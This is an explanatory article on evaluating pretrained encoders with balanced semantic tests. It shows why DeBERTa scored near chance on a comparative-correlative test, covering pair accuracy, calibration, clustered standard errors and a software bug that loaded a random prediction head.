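# Why very large pretrained encoders can score near chance on controlled semantic tests, and what this shows about fine-tuning

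## Encoders, fine-tuning and balanced semantic tests

An encoder is a neural network that takes in a whole text at once and turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The vector for "bank", for example, depends on the words both before and after it. Encoders normally supply vectors that other software uses to sort, score or search documents. Chatbots instead run on decoders, which work from left to right and produce text. Google's BERT made encoders popular in 2018, with versions of 110 million and 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). By the start of 2021, Microsoft had scaled a successor, DeBERTa, to 1.5 billion.

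In 2026, encoders are used to judge large amounts of text with little compute. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) mentions retrieving documents for a language model to use, filtering pretraining data and scoring answers for reinforcement learning. Two current encoder families are ModernBERT and Ettin. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) presented ModernBERT in sizes of 149 and 395 million parameters, and *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) presented Ettin in sizes from 17 million to 1 billion.

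The larger encoders do well on standard benchmarks of language understanding, but some score about fifty percent, which is chance, on two-choice tests designed so that only the meaning gives the answer. Different faults can produce such a score, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how people train and test encoders.

### Pretraining by masked language modelling

Pretraining uses unlabelled text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced masked language modelling, in which the training program hides some of the tokens and the network predicts them from the text on both sides. In the paper's example, "my dog is hairy", the program picks "hairy" and usually replaces it with a blank. The encoder computes a vector for the blank position, and a few final layers, called the prediction head, turn that vector into a probability for each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in the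 vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the hidden word, so it is 4.6 if "hairy" got 0.01 and 0.7 if it got 0.5. Training then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over billions of words.

BERT's training selected 15 percent of the tokens for prediction, compared with 30 percent for ModernBERT. Because the blank never occurs in ordinary use, BERT's training substituted it for only eight tenths of the selected tokens. It replaced another tenth with random words ("my dog is apple") and left the remaining tenth unchanged. Nothing in the input marks which of the visible words must be predicted, so the network has to keep a usable vector for every token.

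The prediction head can contain more than a lookup table. In *DeBERTa*, He, Liu and colleagues (2020) discuss the sentence "a new store opened beside the new mall" with "store" and "mall" hidden. Both blanks follow the word "new", so their immediate contexts are similar, and the network needs their positions in the sentence to tell them apart. DeBERTa adds these absolute positions only after the main stack of layers, just before it computes the word probabilities. Part of what the model uses to fill a blank is therefore outside the encoder itself.

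### Two ways to question an encoder

A tester can question a pretrained encoder without further training by giving it a gap to fill. For example, the item might be "Anna is older than Ben, so Ben is ___ than Anna", with "younger" and "older" as the two candidates. The prediction head might give "younger" a probability of 0.03 and "older" 0.02, and spread the rest over thousands of other words. The usual scoring rule compares only the two candidates, so the item counts as correct, as it would if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.1.

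The other way is to fine-tune. The tester removes the prediction head, adds a small new layer called a classifier head, and trains the whole model on labelled examples of one task. A typical task is natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) pairs the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The official label is neutral, although one of the four people who checked the pair chose entailment.

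BERT handles such an item as a single sequence, premise and hypothesis together, behind a special token that opens every input. The classifier head takes the final vector *C* of that opening token, multiplies it by a weight matrix *W* with one row per label, and converts the results into probabilities:

*p* = softmax(*CWᵀ*)

The same arrangement on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa, whose vectors have 1,536 entries, needs 3 × 1,536 = 4,608 new weights for three labels. These weights start random, so before fine-tuning the classifier's answers are useless whatever the encoder has learned. A head that gives each label a probability of about one third has a loss of about 1.1. Fine-tuning lowers that loss by adjusting the new weights and all the old ones together. Devlin's team found that two to four passes over the labelled data were enough for most benchmark tasks.

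A gap-filling score depends on how much of what the encoder learned in pretraining the prediction head can use. A fine-tuned score also depends on what the encoder learned from the labelled examples, and the score alone does not show how much each contributed. The two scores do not have to rise together. Park and colleagues trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens and found that the encoders kept getting better at filling gaps, as measured by pretraining loss, while fine-tuned scores levelled off after one or two trillion tokens.

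### What the standard benchmarks ask

MNLI, the inference dataset by Williams, Nangia and Bowman, has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten kinds of English, including fiction, telephone calls and government documents. Crowdworkers received a sentence from one of these sources and wrote three new ones: one that had to be true given the first, one that might be true, and one that had to be false. Giving every test item the most frequent label yields about 36 percent accuracy.

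MNLI is also one of the nine tasks in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark built from existing datasets. In other tasks, a model must decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive, whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, or whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a given question. The overall score is an average over the tasks. By July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced eight harder tasks in response.

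DeBERTa's scores on MNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE date from the winter of 2020–21. On MNLI, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 91.7 percent on the kinds of text it had trained on and 91.9 percent on other kinds. It averaged 91.2 on the development data for eight of the nine GLUE tasks. Microsoft's *DeBERTa* model card repeats the MNLI figures but differs from the paper by about a point on one small task and by less than half a point on two others. With an extra fine-tuning technique that slightly perturbs the word vectors, DeBERTa scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE and became the first single model to pass the human average of 89.8.

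| SuperGLUE task | What the model must decide | DeBERTa 1.5B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| MultiRC | Which of several answers about a paragraph are true (F1) | 88.2 | 81.8 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fits a gap in a statement about a news article (F1) | 94.5 | 91.7 |
| CB | Whether a short text commits its speaker to a claim | 97.2 | 98.9 |
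| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 95.9 | 100.0 |

The lead comes entirely from the three tasks about longer passages. On the other five, where one word or one relation between sentences tends to determine the answer, the model scored below people, though mostly by a small margin. Nothing in the table suggests that the model would score near chance.

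Encoders' scores on these tasks have changed little since. The largest Ettin model scored 91.8 on MNLI in 2025, and Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) point out in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* that developers of newer language models rarely report MNLI results.

A high average score can hide failures on particular linguistic phenomena. GLUE included a small diagnostic set of hand-made inference pairs, sorted by the phenomenon each one tests. In 2019, when the best systems had already overtaken people on the main benchmark, they scored 0.42 on the diagnostic set, compared with 0.80 for humans, on a scale where uninformed guessing scores about zero. On some phenomena they were at or below chance.

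### How to build a balanced test

One diagnostic example pairs the sentences "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". Anyone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one sitting still, so the shorter sentence entails the longer one, but the longer one does not entail the shorter. Testing the pair in each direction gives two items with different labels, and a model that looks only at which words the sentences share cannot tell them apart.

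A balanced test applies this throughout: its makers arrange labels, words and word order so that no surface cue predicts the answer. Suppose someone wants to know whether an encoder can use sentences like "the more, the merrier", which linguists call comparative correlatives. A naive item might be:

> The bigger you are, the louder you are. Anna is bigger than Ben, so Anna is ___ than Ben.

The candidates are "louder" and "quieter". "Louder" is right, but an encoder could get there without the rule. It is the only candidate that occurs in the text. Big things and loud things also tend to go together in ordinary writing, and "louder" may just be the word that the prediction head favours in any sentence. To remove these cues, the tester mentions both candidates and then writes a partner item that uses the same words and has the opposite answer:

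> A. The bigger you are, the louder you are. The smaller you are, the quieter you are. Anna is bigger than Ben, so Anna is ___ than Ben.
>
> B. The smaller you are, the louder you are. The bigger you are, the quieter you are. Anna is bigger than Ben, so Anna is ___ than Ben.

A and B differ only in the two rules at the start, where "bigger" and "smaller" are swapped. The correct answer is "louder" for A and "quieter" for B. An encoder that always picks "louder" gets A right and B wrong, and so does one that relies on the association of big with loud. One that picks whichever candidate is nearest the gap chooses "quieter" both times and gets only B right. Each of these habits is perfectly consistent but scores exactly fifty percent, so a score at chance level does not mean that the answers are random.

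The pair can also test a classifier fine-tuned on MNLI. The rules and the comparison of Anna with Ben become the premise, and "Anna is louder than Ben" becomes the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis in A and contradicts it in B.

Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, built a gap-filling test on this pattern, with separate versions that swap the order of the rules, the adjectives or the names. They add that success on it would not prove full understanding. The pair above shows why, since a crude procedure can still solve it by finding "bigger" in the rules and copying the comparative that comes after it. Writing "Ben is smaller than Anna" in half of the items would defeat that procedure too, because it would then look up "smaller" and copy the wrong word, but a test can be balanced only against cues that somebody has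 thought of.

### What can lie behind a score near fifty percent

Six explanations are worth checking:

1. The test has too few items, or items that depend so heavily on one another that they amount to a few, and the score is too imprecise to mean much.
2. The prediction head is faulty or the scoring rule unsuitable, so that what the encoder holds never reaches the score.
3. The fine-tuning run failed and left a classifier that does no better than giving every item the most frequent label.
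4. The benchmark contains label artefacts, accidental features of its construction that predict the label, and the high score that makes the low one surprising did not measure understanding in the first place.
5. The model learned a shortcut in fine-tuning, a rule that works on the training distribution and fails on balanced items.
6. The encoder lacks the knowledge that the test requires.

Several of these explanations can hold at once, and some make others more likely. For example, a benchmark with artefacts rewards shortcuts, and a model that has learned a shortcut may also face a test with too few items to show it clearly. Finding one problem therefore does not rule out the others. Missing knowledge comes last because a low score is evidence for it only to the extent that the other explanations fail.

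The way a model was tested limits the possible explanations for its score. A fine-tuned classifier no longer uses the prediction head, so a defect there cannot explain its answers. A score obtained without fine-tuning cannot be the result of a failed fine-tuning run or a shortcut learned during fine-tuning. Weissweiler and colleagues did not fine-tune the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa that scored between 47 and 49 percent on the comparative correlative before calibration. They only read its probabilities for the masked word, so neither of those two explanations applies to its score.

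## Reading a score near fifty percent

The 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa scored 47 to 49 percent in the second half of a study by Weissweiler and colleagues. They first tested whether encoders can distinguish the comparative correlative from sentences that merely look like it, and found that they can. They then tested whether the same encoders can apply the construction's meaning to a new case, and concluded that they cannot. The first finding is fairly safe, but the second rests on percentages that are harder to interpret than they seem.

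### Recognising the construction

In the first half of the study, the team froze the encoders, averaged each sentence's token vectors at a given layer, and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate real instances of the comparative correlative from lookalikes. Some of the sentences came from a small artificial grammar. For example, "the harder the two cats fight" is half of a comparative correlative, and "the harder two fight the cats" is not. Both contain the same words, so a classifier that used only which words occur would score fifty percent. From the third layer on, the classifier separated them in the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) and DeBERTa, even though it was trained only on the shorter sentences and tested on different vocabulary. On real sentences from a web corpus, it reached at least 80 percent from the middle layers on.

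Word predictions also reflect the form. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (2025) masked 99 comparatives in examples of the construction. In 98 cases, at least 99 percent of the likely fillers were comparatives.

The classifier needs little information to succeed. In the artificial sentences, it only has to detect that "the" follows the comparative. It also had labelled examples to learn from, while the second half of the study provided none, so the contrast between the two halves partly reflects a difference in how the encoder was tested.

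### Applying its meaning

For the second half, the team filled a template with adjectives picked at random. An item on their pattern might read:

> The colder you are, the richer you are. The warmer you are, the poorer you are. Maria is colder than Paul. Therefore, Maria is ___ than Paul.

The candidates are "richer" (correct) and "poorer". Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, including Weissweiler, later acknowledged in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) that such items are hardly natural English.

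The 2022 team used three variants of the item, each to test for a different bias. Reversing the order of the rules reveals a preference for the candidate nearest the gap. Swapping "richer" and "poorer" in the rules reveals a preference for one word, for example because it is common in pretraining text. Swapping Maria and Paul reveals an association between names and adjectives. For each variant, the team counted decision flips, which are items that an encoder got right in one version and wrong in the other. An encoder that applied the rules would have no decision flips.

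| Model | Accuracy, base order | Accuracy, rules reversed | Flips, rules reversed | Flips, adjectives exchanged | Flips, names exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.7 | 64.6 | 27.0 | 75.7 | 2.7 |
| BERT-large | 36.9 | 67.2 | 30.4 | 73.3 | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 61.6 | 52.8 | 9.9 | 76.2 | 2.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.7 | 68.0 | 14.3 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| DeBERTa-base | 49.7 | 49.8 | 0.9 | 99.7 | 1.1 |
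| DeBERTa-large | 50.9 | 51.4 | 7.0 | 94.8 | 2.2 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 47.7 | 49.3 | 5.5 | 89.3 | 2.5 |
| DeBERTa 1.5B | 47.3 | 48.7 | 3.6 | 82.1 | 1.1 |

BERT-large averages 52 percent over the two rule orders, but it scores below chance in the base order and above chance in the reversed one. Reversing the rules raises its accuracy by 30.4 points and changes 30.4 percent of its decisions, so practically every change is from wrong to right. The reversal also puts the right candidate nearest the gap, where the wrong one was before, so BERT evidently tends to choose the last comparative in the text.

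DeBERTa's choices depend heavily on the word and hardly at all on the order. In DeBERTa-base, swapping the adjectives flips 99.7 percent of the decisions, which means the encoder chose the same word both times, although the rules made it right only once. Its 49.7 percent score therefore comes from an almost perfectly predictable pattern rather than from guessing.

### Pair accuracy

On a test made of pairs with the same candidates and opposite answers, pair accuracy counts a pair only if both items are right. It separates models that plain accuracy cannot tell apart:

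| Model | Accuracy | Decision flips | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always prefers the same word | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Knows half the pairs and gets the rest wrong | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The guesser has to guess right twice, which happens a quarter of the time. The last model is odd but possible, because a model might apply the rule backwards for half of the adjectives.

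Weissweiler and colleagues do not report pair accuracy, but it follows from their figures. Adding the accuracy on the base items to the accuracy on the items with exchanged adjectives counts every fully correct pair twice and every flip once. Therefore:

pair accuracy = (base accuracy + exchanged accuracy − flips) / 2

For BERT-large this is (36.85 + 36.46 − 73.31) / 2 = 0. The same arithmetic gives the share of pairs with both items wrong:

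| Model | Same word both times | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| DeBERTa-base | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeBERTa 1.5B | 82% | 6% | 12% |

BERT-large scores below chance because these pairs balance the words but not the position of the right answer. The answer is in the first rule both times, so a model that uses the shortcut of choosing the nearer candidate gets both wrong. It would get both right if the rules appeared in the reverse order. A safer design has four versions of each item, covering both orders of the rules and both assignments of the adjectives. Random guessing gets all four right about 6 percent of the time, and a model that always follows one of these shortcuts never does.

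The guesser's pair accuracy of 25 percent is also a poor pass mark for a model with strong preferences. A model that applies the rule to a tenth of the pairs and picks its favourite word in the rest has an accuracy of 55 percent but a pair accuracy of only 10 percent, although it knows more than the guesser. Comparing the number of pairs that are entirely right with the number that are entirely wrong is more informative. These numbers should be about equal for a model with no grasp of the rule and no habit tied to position. The largest DeBERTa has twice as many wrong pairs as right ones, so its low accuracy does not hide much knowledge. RoBERTa-large has three times as many right pairs as wrong ones, which is at least worth examining further.

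Some newer tests build in this kind of consistency. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests the comparative correlative as a choice between two people. The model is told who works harder and has to pick who becomes stronger, and other items swap the two people. A preference for an adjective cannot determine the answer. Across the Pythia models, which are decoders with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, scores on this construction rose substantially only at the larger sizes.

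*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests large language models on 136 families of easy tasks. Each family has four versions of a task, and the model answers each version four times. A family counts fully only if all 16 answers are right. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8 percent by this stricter measure. Small differences between models also grow under the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on families. An encoder gives the same probabilities each time it reads the same text, so testing one this way requires the different versions but not the repeated answers.

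### Calibration

If a model is biased towards a word regardless of the item, a tester can try to measure the bias and remove it. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) did this in *Calibrate Before Use* with GPT-3, an early large decoder. They gave it two film reviews labelled "Negative" and "Positive", followed by "N/A" in place of a third. "N/A" expresses no sentiment, but GPT-3 assigned "Positive" a probability of 61.8 percent. The remedy is to divide each label's probability for a real item by its probability for "N/A", called the prior, and choose the label with the larger quotient.

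In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) estimated a model's prior preference for an answer from a fragment of the question. For example, they scored the answer "it was 3am" by dividing its probability after "The bar closed because" by its probability after "because" alone. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, this raised the accuracy of a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.5 to 80.0 percent without further training, so a constant preference for one answer can push a capable model's score almost down to chance. But on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a text, the same method lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 57.6 to 53.5 percent.

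For the comparative correlative, Weissweiler and colleagues averaged the prior over five neutral texts. With *S* for the test item, *a* for a candidate adjective and *C*₁ to *C*₅ for the neutral texts, the calibrated score is:

*P*c(*a* | *S*) = *P*(*a* | *S*) / [(*P*(*a* | *C*₁) + … + *P*(*a* | *C*₅)) / 5]

Suppose "poorer" is the right answer, but the head gives "richer" 0.03 and "poorer" 0.02. If its averages on the neutral texts are 0.04 for "richer" and 0.01 for "poorer", dividing by them gives calibrated scores of 0.75 and 2, and the item is now scored as correct.

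The difficulty is to find a text that is neutral and otherwise like the item. The team tried three:

- **Short:** they deleted both rules and kept the comparison of Maria and Paul.
- **Names:** they kept the rules but asked about two people whom the text had not compared.
- **Adjective:** they kept the rules but compared Maria and Paul by an unrelated adjective, such as "older".

These texts remove different biases. The short one contains no rules, so it cannot capture a preference for whichever rule comes last. In BERT-large, it reduced the share of predictions that flipped when the adjectives were exchanged from 73 to 26 percent, but it widened the accuracy gap between the two orders, to 32 versus 73 percent. The names version nearly closed that gap, to 47 versus 54 percent, but predictions still depended heavily on the choice of word, with 89 percent flipping when the adjectives were exchanged.

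Even a text without the rules may not be neutral, since "Maria is colder than Paul" can by itself make "poorer" more likely than "richer". *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a similar problem in tasks with two sentences. When the question and the answer are both "N/A", a model is biased towards "entailment", apparently because the two strings match.

For RoBERTa-large and the largest DeBERTa, calibration changed the accuracies as follows:

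| Model and version | Uncalibrated | Short | Names | Adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, base order | 55.7 | 58.4 | 65.1 | 69.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, rules reversed | 68.0 | 74.5 | 62.7 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, adjectives exchanged | 55.4 | 52.0 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| DeBERTa 1.5B, base order | 47.3 | 53.6 | 54.9 | 54.1 |
| DeBERTa 1.5B, rules reversed | 48.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| DeBERTa 1.5B, adjectives exchanged | 47.6 | 49.4 | 55.3 | 53.6 |

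The paper concludes that the models are "unable to perform clearly above chance". This describes DeBERTa reasonably well but fits RoBERTa-large badly, because seven of RoBERTa-large's nine calibrated scores are between 63 and 78 percent.

Neither of the known habits explains those scores. With adjective calibration, RoBERTa-large scores 69.5 percent when the right answer is far from the gap and 77.8 percent when it is near, and a habit based on distance could not put both above fifty. RoBERTa-large still picks its favourite word for both items in 57 percent of the pairs, but it gets both right in 41 percent and both wrong in only 2 percent, so its answers follow the rules to some extent. It may just be finding "colder" and copying the comparative that comes after it, a crude procedure that would solve all of these versions.

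One reason for caution is that eight models with three calibrations each produce 24 sets of scores, and the best of 24 will look good even if all of them are noise. *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluations, applies statistical corrections for this to all pairwise comparisons between models, including those a tester might prefer not to report. Another reason is that the study has far fewer independent pieces of evidence than sentences.

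### How far luck can go

*An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring* (Abramson and Emami, 2022) tested the large versions of four encoders on 20 sentences modelled on the pronoun puzzles known as Winograd schemas. The encoders scored 55 to 65 percent without fine-tuning and 45 to 55 percent after fine-tuning on a large set of similar puzzles. All four scores fell, but a ten-point drop on 20 items is a difference of two answers, which is weak evidence that fine-tuning damaged the encoders.

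A reviewer compared the scores to coin flips. The probability of getting at least *k* of *n* two-choice items right by guessing is the number of ways to do so, divided by 2ⁿ. For 12 or more out of 20, that is 263,950 / 1,048,576, or 25 percent. The best of the eight scores was 13, and the probability of guessing 13 or more correctly is 13 percent. With eight independent guessers, the chance that at least one scores 13 or more is about two in three. Abramson and Emami agreed that these results meant little by themselves and based their argument on much larger datasets.

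For larger tests a formula is more convenient. The standard error, which is roughly how far a score would typically move if one drew new items of the same kind, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of items. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent confidence interval. A score of fifty percent has an interval of about 28 to 72 percent with 20 items, 40 to 60 with 100, and 47 to 53 with 1,000. So a score of fifty percent on 20 items does not show that a model is at chance, because a model with a true accuracy of 70 percent could also get it. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a true accuracy of 55 percent from guessing, a tester needs nearly 800 items, and all of them must be independent.

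### Items that are not independent

The comparative correlative study has 144,800 sentences. For that many sentences, the formula gives a standard error of 0.13 points, which would put the largest DeBERTa's 47.3 percent twenty standard errors below chance. The total combines all versions of the items, but even with 3,620 items the standard error would be only 0.8 points, and DeBERTa would still be "significantly" below chance. Neither result is credible, because the formula assumes independent observations. The team generated the sentences from 20 adjectives with their antonyms and 33 names, and exchanging the names flips only 1 to 4 percent of the decisions, so two sentences that differ only in their names are almost the same observation.

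Suppose a tester combines 20 antonym pairs with 50 pairs of names to make 1,000 items. The model's answer depends only on the adjectives and happens to be right for 12 of the 20 antonym pairs, so its accuracy is 60 percent. With *n* = 1,000, the formula gives a standard error of 1.5 points and an interval of 57 to 63 percent, which looks clearly better than chance. But the tester has only 20 independent answers, each repeated 50 times. With *n* = 20, the standard error is 11 points and the interval is 39 to 81 percent, which includes 50 percent.

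Real cases usually lie between full dependence and none. If the items come in groups of *m* and the results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With groups of 50, even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the standard error by 2.4. For groups of unequal size, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*))

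Here *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores on two different items, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of items from the same group. If a model tends to get items in the same group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that it tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. Evaluations still often omit such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

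Resampling whole groups does the same job without a formula. For the comparative correlative, a tester would:

1. Group the items by the antonym pair that supplies the two candidates, so that all items with "richer" and "poorer" stay together.
2. Draw 20 groups at random from the 20, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some occur twice or more and others not at all.
3. Compute the score on all items of the drawn groups.
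4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the scores.

Kelly and colleagues resampled whole families of questions in this way. Each item here also contains a second antonym pair, "colder" and "warmer", in the conditions of the rules, so the tester should repeat the procedure with the items grouped by that pair and use the wider of the two intervals. With only 20 groups, even the wider interval tends to be a little too narrow.

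On a balanced test, resampling the difference between fully right and fully wrong pairs is more useful than resampling accuracy. If a model always picks the same word within each group, every resample gives an accuracy of fifty percent, and the interval shrinks to a point. The narrow interval is correct in that new adjectives would not change the score, but it doesn't measure whether the model can use the rules.

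For RoBERTa-large's calibrated score of 69.5 percent, the most pessimistic calculation treats the 20 antonym pairs as 20 single answers and gives an interval of about 49 to 90 percent. This is probably too pessimistic, because any preference for particular words cancels out within a pair and right pairs far outnumber wrong ones. RoBERTa-large is therefore likely to be above chance on this test, but we would need the results for each adjective to tell by how much, and whether its success depends on a handful of them.

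The largest DeBERTa scores 2.7 points below fifty percent, which needs no explanation because the items are not independent. But it also picks the same word in 82 percent of the pairs, regardless of the rules, and that does need explaining. The prediction head computes the probabilities that show this preference, and DeBERTa's head had a fault.

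## Checking the prediction head, the scoring rule and the test items

In a gap-filling test, everything that the tester learns about an encoder passes through the prediction head. DeBERTa's head multiplies the encoder's vector for the blank by a weight matrix and rescales the result, which gives a new vector *z*. It then compares *z* with a stored vector *e* for each word in the vocabulary. With two candidates, the answer depends only on whether one number is positive or negative:

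*z* · (*e*(richer) − *e*(poorer)) + *b*(richer) − *b*(poorer)

Here *b* is a fixed bonus that the head gives each word, and a positive number means "richer". If the weights that produce *z* are wrong, the answer will be useless even if the encoder computes a good vector for the blank.

### A head that the software did not load

Many researchers run encoders with Transformers, a software library from Hugging Face. Microsoft published DeBERTa as a checkpoint, a file that stores each set of trained weights under a name. The library loads the weights by matching these names with the ones in its own code, but the names for DeBERTa's prediction head did not match. They begin with "lm_predictions.lm_head" in the file, but began with "cls.predictions" in the library's code. A forum answer, *How to prevent Transformers from deleting task-head?*, traces the same mismatch in a later model, DeBERTa-v3.

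When a name is missing, the library fills in the corresponding weights with random numbers, prints a warning and returns a model that runs normally. The warning is easy to ignore because a very similar, harmless one appears whenever someone adds a new classifier head for fine-tuning.

*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) lists the mismatch as one of three bugs. The second disabled the step that adds absolute positions just before the word predictions, a step DeBERTa needs to tell "store" from "mall" in its developers' example. The third concerns the distances between tokens and matters only for long texts. Samuel, who works in the University of Oslo's Language Technology Group (LTG), released corrected versions of DeBERTa in four sizes. The model card for the largest, LTG's *DeBERTa (1.5B) fixed version*, lists the same three repairs. The corrected versions keep Microsoft's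 trained weights and change only the software around them.

Some users had noticed the problem earlier. By August 2022, the GitHub user nbroad1881 had posted a replacement that loads the trained head. Hugging Face has since added a working head, but testers can still run into the fault if they keep the default "legacy" setting. According to Hugging Face's documentation for the model by He and colleagues, this setting selects a head that "does not work properly for mask infilling tasks".

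The fault could probably survive for years in such a popular model because most people fine-tuned it and so never used the broken part.

### What the corrected DeBERTa can do without fine-tuning

Samuel gave the corrected 1.5-billion-parameter model the prompts that OpenAI wrote for GPT-3 in 2020 and used its prediction head to choose between the possible answers. The table compares some of the results with those of a GPT-3 model of similar size and with the SuperGLUE scores of fine-tuned DeBERTa. The fine-tuned scores come from different items of the same tasks, so small differences mean little.

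| Task | Corrected DeBERTa, no examples | GPT-3 1.3B, no examples | DeBERTa fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80.8 | 62.4 | 90.4 |
| COPA | 78.9 | 77.0 | 96.8 |
| WSC | 71.2 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
| RTE | 64.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 |
| WiC | 50.5 | 50.0 | 76.4 |

Across all eight SuperGLUE tasks, the corrected model averaged 65.4 without examples. With one solved example in the prompt, it averaged 68.4, close to the 68.9 of the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. A prediction head with random weights could not produce these scores. Samuel does not report the uncorrected model's scores on these tasks, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

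DeBERTa scores at chance on WiC (Word-in-Context), a task about word senses, even though its prediction head works. The prompt contains the two sentences, a question about the word and a space for the answer. "Yes" and "no" are equally often correct. DeBERTa scored 50.3 percent with one solved example and 50.8 with several, and three smaller corrected versions each scored 49.6. GPT-3 did hardly better. Samuel blames the prompt, which worked for none of the models, and describes them all as guessing randomly, but a model that always answered "yes" would also score about 50 percent.

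The same encoder reaches 76.4 percent after fine-tuning on WiC. It either distinguished the word senses already or could learn to do so from a few thousand labelled examples. Either way, the 50.5 percent score does not show that an encoder of this kind cannot represent the difference. Even with a repaired head, the wording of the question can still make the score understate what the encoder represents.

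### Does the fault explain the comparative correlative result?

DeBERTa's answers on the comparative correlative look much like those of a random head. The two items in a pair contain the same words and differ only in how the rules combine them, so the encoder probably produces similar vectors for the blank. A random head turns similar vectors into similar values of *z*, and the relation of *z* to "richer" and "poorer" is arbitrary. The number that decides the answer therefore usually has the same sign in both items, so the head picks the same word twice and is right once. DeBERTa did the same in 82 to 99.7 percent of the pairs, depending on the model's size.

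Other results also fit the explanation that DeBERTa's prediction head was random. Calibration removes a constant preference for a word, so it should improve the accuracy of a trained head that captures some of the rules, as it did for RoBERTa-large. With a random head, only noise would remain. Across the four DeBERTa sizes, all 36 calibrated accuracies reported by Weissweiler and colleagues lie between 41.7 and 55.3 percent. DeBERTa's ranking also changed unexpectedly between the two halves of their study. In the first half, the team read the encoders' vectors directly, without the prediction head, and DeBERTa recognised the construction almost perfectly, beating both RoBERTa and BERT, but RoBERTa was clearly ahead when they read the answers through the head.

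But a trained head with a strong lexical bias would produce a similar pattern. BERT and RoBERTa, whose heads have no such reported fault, picked the same word in 73 to 80 percent of the pairs. The largest DeBERTa is only slightly higher, at 82 percent, but DeBERTa-base is more suspicious, at 99.7 percent. The team later added OPT, a decoder that the fault cannot affect, and it also failed, so the negative finding does not depend on DeBERTa alone.

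It is unclear which prediction head Weissweiler and colleagues used, because they name the Hugging Face library for the first half of the study but do not describe how they loaded the models for the second. They announced that they would publish their code, which should show which head they used. It is reasonable to infer that the fault contributed to DeBERTa's score, since the library's ordinary way of loading the model at the time produced a prediction head with random weights. However, no rerun with the corrected weights appears to have been published.

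The same doubt applies to other results from those years. For instance, on Abramson and Emami's 20 pronoun puzzles, DeBERTa without fine-tuning scored five points below RoBERTa, a difference of one answer. Even so, a tester would now want to know how Abramson and Emami loaded the prediction head.

### How to test a head

Ten easy sentences are enough to detect a random head, whereas a two-choice test needs hundreds. Given "Paris is the capital of ___" or "She unlocked the door with her ___", a trained head should rank the obvious word first or nearly first. DeBERTa-base has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, so a random head would rank the right one first only about once in 50,000 attempts. Another check is to load the model twice without fixing the seed. The probabilities will differ between loads if the head is random and stay the same if it is trained.

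The next check uses easy sentences in the same format as the real test, such as "Maria is richer than Paul. Therefore, Paul is ___ than Maria", with "richer" and "poorer" as candidates. A model that fails here has trouble with the candidates or the sentence frame, so its failure on the harder items is not evidence of a specific problem with the comparative correlative.

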